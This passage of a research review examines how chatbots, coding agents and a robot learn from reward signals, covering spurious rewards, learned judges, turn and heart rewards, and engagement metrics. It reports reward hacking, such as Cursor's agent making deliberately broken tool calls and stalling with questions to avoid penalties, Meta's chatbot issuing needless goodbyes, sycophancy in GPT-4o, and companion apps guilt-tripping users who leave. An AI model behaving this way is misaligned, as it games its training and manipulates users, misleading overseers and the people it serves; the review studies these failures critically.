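A random reward contains no information, so it can't have taught the model any mathematics. Shao and colleagues found that training instead strengthened the model's habit of writing solutions as computer code, without running it. Solutions written this way were more often correct, and their share rose from 65 percent to over 90 percent with spurious rewards. They attribute the increase to the training algorithm, GRPO, which samples several replies to each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. GRPO also limits the size of each update, which they argue favours whatever the model was already likely to write. Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models, which lacked such a helpful habit, often gained nothing.

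Other researchers dispute the explanation. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, describes evidence that the Qwen model had seen the test before. Given the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 problem, the model could reconstruct the rest for 54.6 percent of the problems, compared with 3.8 percent for a Llama model. On a benchmark it had not seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains. A third group argues that the update limit has too little effect to matter and that strong models outside the Qwen family also improve. According to the review, the question is still open.

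The size of the gains is also uncertain because the starting scores may be too low. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reproduced the difference between Qwen and Llama, but found that the base Qwen models do much worse when prompts use their official chat template. Some of the gain from training may only make up for an unsuitable prompt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu, who compared the scores in several such papers with official ones, argue that training should at least raise scores more than adding a few worked examples to the prompt does. Xin and colleagues report two starting scores for the untrained Qwen model on MATH500, 50.8 percent in one table and 61.7 percent in another, where they sampled its answers differently.

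Neither memorised test problems nor the update limit fully explains the results for format and length. On three test sets that are probably free of leaked problems, the average score of Xin and colleagues' Qwen model rose from 5.2 to 18.8 percent, while the model trained on correct answers reached 16.3. When they removed the update limit, the Qwen model still averaged 55.0 on the original tests.

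Two more recent papers reach different conclusions about random rewards. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) traces the gains to parts of the network that retrieve memorised answers. However, it treats every question that went from wrong to right as leaked, so it could include answers that became right only because the model fixed its formatting. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained an OLMo 2 model with coin-toss rewards on strings of random tokens, which contain no problem to remember. The results differed sharply depending on whether the string came with an instruction to solve a maths problem. The paper suggests that a prompt can draw out useful behaviour, which some random updates then reinforce, and reports the same pattern in Qwen and Llama models.

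These accounts differ on whether training brought out a memory, a habit of writing code or a way of presenting answers, but in all of them the model already had it before training. So if satisfaction rises after a chatbot is trained on a structural reward, the rise might come from the training procedure and that particular model rather than the reward, and another model might not improve at all. *Spurious Rewards* recommends testing several model families and including a meaningless reward as a control.

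### Exploiting a learned judge

The reward models used in RLHF are learned judges that score the text itself, but a policy can still raise its score through the form of its responses. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter model to act as a counsellor, using a judge fitted to clinical psychologists' preferences. The judge's score kept rising during 200 training steps, but on an outside benchmark, where another language model rates simulated counselling sessions from 1 to 6, the policy peaked at 3.69 and then fell to about 3.39.

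By the end of training, about 60 percent of the policy's replies began with "Okay", up from almost none. It also often asked several questions at once or offered a choice of topics. In one example, someone says that they smiled that day because they met their wife after her dentist's appointment and had ice cream. The policy misunderstands and asks what she was like "on that first date", then asks whether they would rather talk about their family or something else.

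Neither kind of question is necessarily bad in a single reply, and a psychologist comparing two isolated replies might reasonably prefer the one that explores more. But these questions become tiresome when every reply contains them. Baldo and colleagues therefore trained the policy on whole conversations. The policy wrote up to four replies to a simulated patient, and the judge saw the earlier conversation when scoring each one, so it could in principle have penalized repeated use of these questions. The benchmark score still rose and then fell while the judge's score kept rising, and the policy again learned to stack questions and build options into them.

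Their remedy is a list of penalties that changes during training. Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 recent replies, with labels showing which ones the judge scored above average for their prompt. It looks for bad habits among the high-scoring replies and can add one new penalty to the list. A smaller model then checks every reply against the list, and the policy receives

judge's score − 0.5 × number of penalties triggered

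The system removes a penalty from the list when it no longer applies to any reply in a step. Without this system, the average reply in the counselling experiment showed more than four of the listed habits by the end. The penalty for four habits would be 2 points, about twice the average score the judge gave those replies.

The counselling policy finished at 3.84 with the penalties and 3.39 without them. Its score for natural, unformulaic communication improved most, from 2.52 to 3.66. A story-writing policy finished at 60.8 out of 100 with the penalties and 56.0 without them. Two other language models rated the same counselling sessions and also scored the penalised policy higher, but no people rated the sessions.

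The habits the method found should be treated with some caution, because the instructions to the model that writes the penalties already mention excessive length and stacked questions as typical tricks, so it was likely to look for them. Word counts still show that the wider problem was real. Without penalties, almost every story contained the word "galactic" by the end of training, whatever the prompt asked for.

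These experiments also give recent evidence that learned judges favour length and formatting. Models trained on the judge alone wrote longer replies. Several counselling penalties were for padding, such as restating what the person had just said or explaining why an exercise works. Others were for heavy use of dashes and, in the training on whole conversations, for numbered step-by-step plans. In the story-writing experiment, penalties for excessive length were added to the list three times.

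Correcting the judge did not solve the problem. Baldo and colleagues added about 15,000 pairs to the judge's original 30,000, each contrasting a good reply with one that showed a listed habit, and trained a new policy on the result. The benchmark score again rose and then fell. They describe the new policy's habits as mostly different, but they still list stacked questions and questions with built-in options. They also list replies that were too short, such as ending a conversation with just "Night."

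## What do chatbots and robots learn when rewarded for replies, turns or closings?

Researchers have also tested signals from users as rewards for telephone systems, chatbots and a robot. Much of what these systems learned was reasonable, such as repeating fewer questions or being more cheerful. But when one team selected a chatbot's messages for getting any reply, the messages seem to have become more controversial, and people liked them no better. Most of these experiments were small or used models that are weak by current standards, and some selected among a model's replies without training it.

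### Charging for every turn

Developers of task-oriented dialogue systems, which help people with things like finding a restaurant or a bus, have long charged the policy for each turn. In 2017, Ultes, Budzianowski and colleagues, in *Domain-independent User Satisfaction Reward Estimation for Dialogue Policy Learning*, gave the usual reward as

20 × success − number of turns

where success is 1 if the caller got the right information and 0 otherwise. If the reward only counted turns, the policy would do best by ending every call immediately. The success term makes some extra turns worth their cost. Another question takes one turn, so it pays whenever it raises the chance of success by more than 5 percentage points, since 5 percent of 20 is 1. *Offline RL by Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning for Conversation Optimization* (2025) describes a similar device, which shrinks the final reward as the number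 of steps grows and so stops an agent from asking clarifying questions indefinitely.

Success is hard to measure outside a laboratory, because a program can only check it if it knows what the caller wanted. Ultes and colleagues therefore replaced it with an estimate of satisfaction on a scale from 1 to 5:

5 × (estimated satisfaction − 1) − number of turns

Their estimator used 16 measures that don't depend on the caller's goal, such as the number of exchanges, how often the system repeated its last question, and how confident the speech recogniser was. They fitted it to 200 calls to a bus information line, which three experts had rated turn by turn. Averaged over the five possible ratings, it matched the experts 55 percent of the time. That figure was inflated because parts of the same call could appear in both the training and the test data. *Improving Interaction Quality Estimation with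 BiLSTMs* (Ultes, 2020) tested a rebuilt version of the estimator without splitting any call between the two sets. It scored 44 percent, though it was within one point of the experts' rating 86 percent of the time.

The 2017 team used the estimator to train policies for six other tasks, such as finding a hotel or choosing a laptop. The callers were simulated, and the system misunderstood them at one of three error rates. These are averages over the six tasks:

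| Error rate | Reward based on | Task success | Estimated satisfaction | Turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Success | 93.2% | 3.11 | 5.8 |
| 0% | Satisfaction | 92.5% | 3.42 | 5.6 |
| 15% | Success | 73.0% | 2.71 | 7.2 |
| 15% | Satisfaction | 70.7% | 3.28 | 6.2 |
| 30% | Success | 59.5% | 2.47 | 8.2 |
| 30% | Satisfaction | 55.2% | 2.87 | 7.5 |

When the system understood everything, the satisfaction reward led to almost the same success rate as the success reward, even though it never uses the caller's goal. With errors, it produced shorter calls with higher estimated satisfaction, but they succeeded a little less often. Only four of the 18 differences in success were statistically significant, but all four favoured the success reward. The largest was for hotels in Cambridge at the 15 percent error rate, where the satisfaction reward lowered success from 79 to 66 percent and raised estimated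 satisfaction from 2.69 to 3.21. A developer who tracked only estimated satisfaction would have thought the policy trained on the satisfaction reward was better.

Ultes and colleagues suggest that when a call is full of misunderstandings, succeeding makes little difference to satisfaction. Under their formula, if success raises the satisfaction estimate by only one point, it adds 5 to the reward instead of 20, and another question has to raise the chance of success by 20 percentage points to be worth asking. A policy trained this way would give up sooner, which fits the shorter calls.

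They also trained policies on real telephone calls about Cambridge restaurants, with callers recruited online. The two rewards led to about the same success rate, but the policies trained on estimated satisfaction repeated themselves less, and callers were slightly more satisfied with them. In one sample call, a policy trained on success asked about the price range three times in a row. In another, a policy trained on satisfaction asked the caller to confirm "international" twice, with a different question in between. The estimator counts a question as repeated only if it is the same as the one just before, so it would have missed this repetition. The policy could have learned to exploit this gap, but one call can't establish that it did.

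In the 2020 simulations, Ultes used a neural network that takes in the measures turn by turn, and the loss of success nearly disappeared. Average success at the three error rates was 98, 91 and 82 percent, compared with 98, 92 and 83 percent for the success reward. The better estimator accounts for only part of the improvement, because the old one reached 98, 89 and 81 percent in the same simulations. In *Is the User Enjoying the Conversation?*, Rojas-Barahona (2021) instead estimated satisfaction from representations of the text, and reports that using the estimate as a reward greatly improved task success. So the words may contain useful information that the interaction measures don't capture.

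These policies also had little opportunity to misbehave because they chose among 16 to 25 general actions, such as requesting or confirming a detail. Unlike a language model, they couldn't flatter a caller, reword a question or start an argument.

### Selecting for a reply

In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023) used 3.1 million messages that Meta's BlenderBot had sent to members of the public, along with what each person did next. They trained a classifier to predict each signal, such as whether the person replied at all, from the conversation so far and the bot's latest message. Without retraining the chatbot, they then had a 3-billion-parameter BlenderBot model write 20 candidate messages and kept the one with the highest predicted score.

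| Messages selected for | People preferred the selected message | People preferred the ordinary one | Controversial | Unfriendly | Seeking information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (ordinary BlenderBot) | – | – | 17% | 9% | 32.5% |
| Any reply | 32% | 33% | 24.5% | 12.5% | 47.5% |
| A reply of at least 20 words | 43% | 31% | 17% | 12.5% | 46% |
| A reply of at least 5 words | 36% | 31% | 19% | 9.5% | 56% |
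| A joyful reply of at least 5 words | 36.5% | 27% | 8.5% | 6% | 49% |

Five crowdworkers compared each pair of messages, and the majority decided which was preferred. Pairs without a majority counted as ties. Pang and colleagues used a language model, GPT-3.5, to classify single messages as controversial, unfriendly or seeking information, and it agreed with them more than 90 percent of the time on these simpler questions. They had also tried using it to judge preferences, but it agreed with their own choices only 64.5 percent of the time, compared with 86 percent for the crowdworkers.

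Selecting for any reply gave the worst results. Pang and colleagues suggest that the selected messages may have provoked people into answering once more. The theory of user-side rewards would predict this. Selection raised the classifier's average score for getting a reply only slightly, from 0.957 out of 1 for ordinary messages to 0.999, but it noticeably changed the tone.

The exact size of that change is uncertain. The percentages seem to be based on 200 messages per signal. If those were independent samples, a rise from 17 to 24.5 percent would occur by chance about 6 percent of the time, and a rise from 9 to 12.5 percent about a quarter of the time. The finding of no gain in preference is based on only 100 comparisons. The difference between signals is much more certain, because 24.5 percent of messages selected for any reply were controversial, compared with 8.5 percent of those selected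 for a joyful one.

Selecting for long user replies worked better. The resulting messages were clearly preferred and no more controversial, although they were unfriendly as often as when selecting for any reply. Pang and colleagues point out that a long reply could be a tirade against the bot. They also tried to predict how many turns or words remained in the conversation, but their classifiers were right less than 60 percent of the time on balanced data, and they dropped the idea. They describe their results as effects of optimising for conversation length, but they tested only signals from the user's next message.

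The joy signal is only partly structural, because a second classifier has to read the user's message for emotion. But it doesn't evaluate what the bot said, so a pleasant falsehood could score well. Pang and colleagues worry that a bot that avoids controversy might also avoid serious subjects, such as injustice or a user's bad day. Every signal in the table also made the bot seek information more often, usually by asking questions, which is an easy way to keep someone talking.

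Choosing the best of 20 candidate messages can make a behaviour at most 20 times as common, so a trick the model uses once in 10,000 messages could reach at most one in 500. Reinforcement learning has no such limit and might find provocations that would rarely appear among the 20 candidates.

### Learning from recorded conversations

Training on live users is slow and risky, but a simulated user that never ends a conversation early is of little use when the reward depends on people staying. *Dialogue Model Optimization via Agent Game and Adaptive Tree-based GRPO* (2026) trained its simulated user to end conversations when real users did, and checked it by comparing the lengths of simulated and real conversations in the same contexts. But the simulator could end conversations at the right time for different reasons than people do. The policy would then learn to keep the simulator in the conversation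 and might still bore people.

Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019), in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, used logs. They collected about 14,000 exchanges between people and more than 40 small chatbots, then trained new bots on this data without letting them try anything out on users. One reward was for long conversations. In a conversation of N utterances, utterance n earned

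N × γ^(N − n)

where γ is a discount, which they list as 0.5 for training. In a conversation of ten utterances, the ninth would earn 5, the eighth 2.5 and the first about 0.02. Longer conversations earn more, but most of the reward goes to whatever the bot said just before the user left. That is an odd way to encourage people to stay.

Researchers trained separate bots on separate rewards, with a KL penalty, and crowdworkers rated each bot from 1 to 7 after chatting with it. Average quality ratings were low for all three bots: 2.20 for the one rewarded for conversation length, 2.29 for the one rewarded for asking questions, and 2.47 for the one rewarded for positive sentiment in the user's messages. The margins of error were 0.3 to 0.4, so the order could easily be different in another sample.

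Some of the bots learned something other than what the reward was meant to encourage. The one rewarded for getting users to write more became very polite, but didn't reliably get new users to write longer messages. Jaques and colleagues suspect that they had too little data. The reward for laughter counted occurrences of "ha" in the user's message and produced the most supportive and cheerful bot. If the program counted those two letters wherever they appeared, it also counted words like "what" and "that", so the bot may have been rewarded partly for getting longer messages.

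Without the KL penalty, a bot trained on all the rewards together mostly learned to exploit the easiest ones. It asked a question every turn and filled every message to the 30-token limit, with lines such as "where did you say to me?"

In a follow-up with about 45,000 exchanges, *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning*, Jaques, Shen and colleagues (2020) first checked which signals were higher for messages that users had upvoted. Conversation length wasn't, so they left it out of training. Even the signals that passed this check made poor rewards. The bot that drew the most positive reactions from users scored 1.98 for quality and 2.30 for diversity, while the model it started from scored 2.65 and 4.05. The trained bots repeated themselves more, and Jaques and colleagues think the bots had settled on a narrow range of conversations that had earned high rewards in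 the logs.

### Longer chats and returning users

Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, worked with far more users. Their company, Chai Research, runs an app where people chat with bots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. As in the BlenderBot study, they didn't retrain the chatbot. The chatbot, which had 6 billion parameters, wrote several replies (four by default), and a smaller model picked the one with the best predicted reaction.

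They compared three versions of the smaller model over thirty days, each with its own group of new users. One predicted whether the user would continue the conversation, another whether the user would accept the reply without pressing a button for a different one, and the third whether both would happen. The table shows changes relative to a group whose replies were not selected.

| Replies selected for | Conversation length | Users still active on day 30 |
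|---|---|---|
| Continuing | +23.6% | +12.1% (± 4.4) |
| No request for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% (± 4.5) |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% (± 4.5) |

Selecting for continuation lengthened conversations most but raised retention least. If the margins are standard errors, the retention gap between the first two versions is about two standard errors, which is suggestive but not conclusive. Combining both signals beat the second version by 5.6 points, which could easily be chance. Still, conversation length clearly didn't reliably predict which version people would return to.

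The paper's abstract overstates the link between conversation length and retention. According to the abstract, the method raised conversation length by up to 70 percent, which "translates to" a rise in retention of more than 30 percent. But the version with 30 percent higher retention lengthened conversations by only 16.8 percent, and the 70 percent came from separate tests. The posted paper also contains a few unfilled placeholders, such as "X%" in place of a result.

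Irvine and colleagues report conversation length, requests for another reply, retention and star ratings, but they don't describe the content of the selected replies. Even retention shows only that people came back. The selected replies might have been funnier, more flattering or more provocative. This would have been worth checking, because BlenderBot's messages became more controversial under a very similar rule.

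They reward conversation length in almost the opposite way to Jaques and colleagues' formula. In the simplest version, they label the last reply before the user leaves as bad and every earlier reply as good, while the formula gives late replies the most credit. Both methods can be described as rewarding long conversations, but that description omits how credit is divided among replies, which could strongly affect a policy's behaviour.

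Irvine and colleagues also found that adding one second to the app's response time shortened conversations by 3 percent, and adding two seconds shortened them by 6 percent. People who had asked GPT-4o for advice found slower replies more thoughtful, but users of this entertainment app apparently left sooner.

### A robot with six ways of talking

Song, Okafuji and colleagues (2026), in *What you reward is what you learn*, tested three rewards on the same machine. They put a small talking robot next to the floor map in a Japanese shopping mall for 12 days, where it gave directions and chatted with visitors. Before each encounter, the system chose one of three speaking speeds and either concise or detailed answers. It learned from one of these rewards at a time:

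- **Rating:** the visitor gave at least 6 out of 7 for satisfaction.
- **Closing:** the conversation ended with thanks or a goodbye.
- **Turns:** the visitor spoke at least twice.

Visitors entered the ratings on a tablet, while three of the researchers watched by video and decided the other two rewards by majority vote. The system chose among the six settings using Thompson sampling. It kept a range of plausible success rates for each setting, drew one number at random from each range and used the setting with the highest draw. This method uses successful settings more and more often but still occasionally tries uncertain ones.

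Over about 480 encounters per reward, the most common choice was normal speed with detailed answers when the reward was based on ratings (50.0 percent of encounters), normal speed with concise answers when it was based on closings (30.8 percent), and slow speech with concise answers when it was based on turns (42.4 percent). Song and colleagues conclude that the definition of the reward "fundamentally alters the learned behavior". They reason, for example, that concise answers let people finish their business and leave, while detailed ones prolong the conversation.

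Their own data make that doubtful, though it is believable. They also ran the robot for 450 encounters, using all six settings about equally often. For each reward, the table first gives the success rate while the system was learning from it, then the rate in the equal-use run.

| Setting | High rating | Closing | At least two turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, concise | 41% / 42% | 33% / 27% | 60% / 41% |
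| Slow, detailed | 49% / 40% | 0% / 29% | 25% / 51% |
| Normal, concise | 63% / 63% | 39% / 24% | 56% / 47% |
| Normal, detailed | 61% / 57% | 36% / 43% | 50% / 64% |
| Fast, concise | 38% / 74% | 39% / 50% | 44% / 67% |
| Fast, detailed | 56% / 72% | 0% / 47% | 60% / 76% |

In the equal-use run, fast speech did best on all three rewards. The setting favoured for closings had the lowest closing rate of the six, and the one favoured for turns was also the worst at getting a second turn. Song and colleagues leave this run out of their main comparison because it took place mostly on holidays, while the others took place mostly on weekdays, with different visitors. That is a good reason not to compare the two numbers in a cell, but the second numbers all seem to come from the same 450 encounters, and among those visitors largely the same settings did best on all three rewards.

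Some of the learned preferences were also weak. Four settings had closing rates between 33 and 39 percent, which are too close to tell apart with about 100 trials each. The two settings with no closings were tried only eight and nine times. Normal speed with concise answers earned slightly more high ratings than the detailed version, which the system chose most often, probably because it had done better early on. With so little data, different groups of visitors or a few lucky encounters could have produced three different favourites even if the choice of reward made no difference.

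The action space also limits what the experiment can show about chatbots. The robot could learn only how fast to talk and how much detail to give, so it could not learn to provoke visitors or hold back directions. This restriction made it fairly safe for the robot to learn from the public, and a developer could do the same with a chatbot by letting the reward adjust only a few harmless settings.

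### When is another turn a good thing?

The telephone systems penalized each turn and the Chai app rewarded it, which makes sense for their products. Someone who calls about a bus wants the departure time, and every extra question delays it, while someone who chats with a fictional character wants the conversation itself. In a survey, the researcher may be the one who wants long answers. *AURA* (2025) describes a survey chatbot that adapts during a session to the length, self-disclosure, emotion and specificity of people's answers, and reports a moderate improvement that was barely statistically significant (p = 0.044).

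The type of product doesn't always determine whether a long conversation is a good sign. TRACE's coefficient for the number of turns was negative even in casual conversation, where the makers of a companion app would expect it to be positive. The participants in that study didn't much like the assistant, so a long conversation may have meant that it kept misunderstanding them. In an app that people open for fun, a long conversation more often means that they are enjoying it, though the BlenderBot results suggest that they might also be arguing.

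A general-purpose assistant poses another problem because the same person may want a quick answer in the morning and company in the evening. A fixed penalty per turn would encourage the assistant to cut the evening chat short, and a fixed bonus would encourage it to prolong the morning exchange. If the developer rewarded turns in some tasks and penalized them in others, a policy that influences how the system classifies the task could steer people towards the kind of conversation that earns more reward.

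Song and colleagues' closing reward avoids some of this because it depends on how a conversation ends, not how long it lasts. A person who says thanks probably got something out of it, while one who leaves midway may not have, and a turn count doesn't distinguish between them. Rewarding closings would still be risky for an agent with more freedom than the robot had. People tend to return a goodbye out of politeness, so a chatbot could earn the reward by saying goodbye first, whether or not it had helped.

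## What do deployed assistants show about learning from usage?

Meta trained a chatbot that learned to say goodbye because goodbyes scored well. Its researchers described the signal they used and the behaviour that followed, which makes this unusually good evidence about what a deployed assistant learns from its users. The evidence about ChatGPT is weaker because the public knows much more about how it behaved than why. Studies of chat logs and experiments with users can show that certain messages precede or even cause longer conversations, but not that a developer's reward taught a model to write those messages.

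### A reward for hearts

Users of Meta's chatbot, Meta AI, can react to a message with a heart. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) turned these reactions into a reward. Only about 0.1 percent of messages get a heart, so they trained a classifier to read a conversation and predict how likely the latest reply was to get one. They then trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on predicted hearts, helpfulness and safety, with a KL penalty. The helpfulness and safety scores came from models fitted to expert annotators' preferences. They compared three versions of the trained model on live users, with at least a million prompts for each.

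| Weight on hearts | Hearts in the live test | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The gains are relative, so a 28 percent gain is about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 messages. The 95 percent confidence interval for the smaller gain runs from about 1 to 19 percent, and is probably too narrow because it treats prompts as independent when one person may send many. Safety scores also fell. The paper's introduction says the 28 percent gain came "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", which is hard to reconcile with a 16 percent drop in helpfulness.

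The most visible change was in tone. Replies became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. Reply length changed by at most 2 percent. Han and colleagues had checked beforehand that the classifier's scores correlated only weakly with length, which probably helped avoid the longer replies that other learned judges have caused.

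The version with the highest weight on hearts also began ending conversations needlessly. When one user typed gibberish several times, it replied with a goodbye each time. People often give a heart as they finish a conversation that went well, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. Goodbyes in the logs usually came when the user was ready to leave, but the classifier would tend to score a goodbye well whenever the policy wrote it.

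The heart reward scored one reply at a time, so a reply lost no reward for ending the conversation before the user could ask another question. Each of the three rewards also had its own set of prompts, which seems to mean that the replies scored for hearts were not also scored for helpfulness. Replies from both versions trained on hearts contained about half as many follow-up questions as replies from the version that wasn't. Han and colleagues report seeing reward hacking only in the most optimised version, but one of their examples of high-scoring replies, apparently from the moderate version, answers a greeting with "It was nice chatting with you."

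The policy learned to say goodbye more often, which scored well with the classifier but probably contributed little to the gain in real hearts. The share of replies containing "bye" rose by about 2.1 percentage points. If those extra goodbyes earned hearts at twice the usual rate, they would account for only about 2 of the 28 extra hearts per 100,000 messages, and a goodbye at the wrong moment probably earned less than that. The rest presumably came from the warmer tone.

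Han and colleagues suggest rewarding hearts only when a reply already scores high on helpfulness. A goodbye would then earn the reward when the user was leaving, but not in reply to a greeting. They left this for future work and instead limited the problem by keeping the weight on hearts low.

One reason for choosing hearts was that they correlated with retention. A user whose share of hearted messages on the first day was 10 percentage points higher had 8 percent higher odds of being active in the second week. But in the live test, the trained model raised the share of hearted messages by only 0.028 percentage points. Even if the relationship were causal, that would raise the odds of retention by about 0.02 percent. The trained model might still have affected retention in other ways, through its tone or its goodbyes, but the gain in hearts is almost no evidence either way.

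### A coding agent trained on its users

Cursor, which makes a coding tool, trains its model Composer on live use. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a cycle of about five hours in which they collect billions of tokens from users' interactions, turn the users' responses into rewards, update the model, test it for regressions and release it. In a live test of Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28 percent more often, users sent 3.13 percent fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and response time fell by 10.3 percent. Cursor gives no margins of error. It also doesn't publish the full reward, so the reward may not include all of these measures.

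Composer learned at least two ways to avoid bad scores. An agent like this calls tools, for example to read a file or run a command, and each call has to follow a set format. Cursor originally discarded examples with an invalid call, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail.

Suppose, for illustration, that a success earns 1, a failure earns −1, and the model has a 30 percent chance of success. Trying earns −0.4 on average, while a broken call earns nothing because the example disappears from the data. Training made failed attempts less likely but did not do the same for broken calls, so the share of broken calls on hard tasks could grow. Jackson and colleagues fixed this by counting broken calls as failures. A broken call in this example would then earn −1, so trying would again be the better choice.

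The other problem was that Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it didn't write. Some of the questions would have been useful when a request was ambiguous, but nothing in the reward ever reversed the incentive to ask, so the editing rate would have kept falling steeply. The team noticed the fall through monitoring and changed the reward, though they don't say how. A penalty for each turn, like the one in the telephone systems, would be one way to discourage unnecessary questions.

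These signals differ in how much they depend on content:

| Signal | Role | Purely structural? |
|---|---|---|
| Heart on a message (Meta) | Training data for the classifier | No: the user is approving of a message, and the classifier reads the text |
| Validity of a tool call (Cursor) | Filter, later a penalty | Yes, agent-side: a program can check the format |
| Edit stays in the code (Cursor) | Result in the live test | Nearly: a program can compare versions, but users keep code largely because it works |
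| Dissatisfied follow-up (Cursor) | Result in the live test | No: a person or program has to interpret the message |
| Response time (Cursor) | Result in the live test | Yes, agent-side |

So neither company trained on form alone. The broken calls are still a fairly pure example of a structural failure, because a format check determined which examples counted.

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is harder to get away with in live use, because real users want to get things done and each attempted hack "essentially becomes a bug report". This argument is reasonable for code, which users can run, but weaker for conversation. Users know something went wrong when they receive a broken tool call, but they may simply enjoy unearned praise.

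### Teasers and return rates at OpenAI

According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), an update to GPT-5.3 Instant on 16 March 2026 reduced "teaser-style phrasing" at the end of ChatGPT's replies, such as "You'll never believe…" and "I can tell you these three things that…". Its replacement, GPT-5.5 Instant, "asks fewer unnecessary follow-up questions", according to the notes for May.

A reward for getting another message would favour endings like these. But the release notes give no cause, and the behaviour alone can't reveal one, because different rewards can produce similar behaviour. Cursor's agent learned to ask unnecessary questions from a reward based on edits, and BlenderBot sought information more often when Meta's researchers selected its messages to get any reply. Meta's chatbot learned to ask fewer questions from a reward based on users' reactions.

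The teasers may have a more ordinary explanation. People who compare replies may like an offer of further help, and training on their choices could exaggerate it. The teasers might also be an overcorrection from the previous update, on 3 March, which was meant to reduce "unnecessary dead ends" in conversation, though that is a guess from the timing. OpenAI's decision to remove the phrasing is only weak evidence that it wasn't simply seeking more turns, because a company that cared only about usage might also remove phrasing that irritated people enough to drive them away.

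OpenAI has been more explicit about what it measures. *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says the company cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for, and that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. The company also tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, which it takes as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. Return visits are a purely structural signal, and people may come back for other reasons.

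*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) is a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. It reports that the rate at which users returned daily or weekly had become an important measure by April 2025, when OpenAI was choosing an update to GPT-4o. Engineers had narrowed many candidates to a handful using intelligence and safety scores. According to four employees, users in live tests preferred a version known internally as HH and were more likely to return to it daily.

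The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate the user. OpenAI released it anyway on 25 April. Users immediately complained about its flattery, and within two days the company decided to restore the previous version. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later said the previous version had also been too sycophantic.

The cause is partly known in this case. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's teams found they had given too much weight in training to exchanges that users liked. OpenAI said in May 2025 that the update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and that several changes that had each looked beneficial may have combined to cause the sycophancy. A Wall Street Journal report, quoted by ziyunli in *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, adds that GPT-4o learned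 from users' choices between pairs of replies, and that early versions trained heavily on such signals improved little on science or reasoning. Users judge what a reply said when they make these clicks and choices, so rewards based on them are not structural.

OpenAI seems to have used return rates differently, to help decide which trained model to release. Nothing in these accounts shows that it trained HH on them. Choosing a model this way is also optimisation, like picking the best of several candidate messages, except that each candidate is a whole model. The effect is weak with only a handful of candidates, but it can build up if each new version starts from the last one chosen. Return rates could therefore shape a company's model even if the company truthfully says it doesn't train on them.

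Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the newer, safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily active users by 5 percent by the end of the year. This documents a commercial incentive, but it doesn't show whether or how that goal affected the training of any later model.

### What companion apps do when people say goodbye

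De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied what chatbots in companion apps such as Chai do when someone tries to leave. They first found, in three sets of real conversations with chatbots, that people said goodbye in 12 to 23 percent of conversations, and more often in longer ones. A goodbye gives the software a recognisable moment to intervene.

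They then tested six popular apps, including Replika, Character.ai and Chai. GPT-4o played the user, chatted for four exchanges and said goodbye, although the paper's abstract calls these "real farewells". Across 1,200 farewells, 37 percent of the apps' replies used one of six manipulative tactics, such as making the user feel guilty for leaving or offering to show them a selfie before they left.

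In experiments with 3,300 American adults, De Freitas and colleagues controlled which farewell each person received. Manipulative farewells raised engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times, though the baseline may have been very low, since most people who say goodbye presumably leave. Because the farewells were assigned, this is good evidence that the manipulative ones cause people to stay longer, at least in a simulated chat. Anger and curiosity explained the effect, not enjoyment.

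A reward that counts turns would reinforce manipulative farewells even if every extra message were a complaint. A reward based on whether users return might not, because people who received these farewells also reported a stronger intention to quit. That would fit the live tests in the Chai app, where the longest chats didn't coincide with the best retention.

The audit doesn't show how the apps came to do this. De Freitas and colleagues point to the companies' financial incentives, because longer use brings in more advertising and subscription revenue. But a clingy farewell could also come from a character prompt, or from fiction and role-play in the training data. Even Chai may have replaced its published 2023 method by the time of the audit. To show that a reward was responsible, researchers would have to compare the same chatbot before and after training on it.

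### Long conversations in logs from harmed users

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) studied the most serious cases. The researchers collected 391,562 messages from 19 people who had shown signs of delusional thinking in conversations with chatbots. These people or their families said the experience had been harmful. A language model labelled each message for 28 features, such as romantic interest or a claim by the chatbot to be sentient. On a sample, its labels agreed moderately well with the researchers' own.

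When a message from either side expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was more than twice as long on average as after other messages. Conversations also tended to be longer when the chatbot claimed to be sentient. Moore and colleagues say these topics could either promote heavy use or result from it. A person's growing attachment could also cause both.

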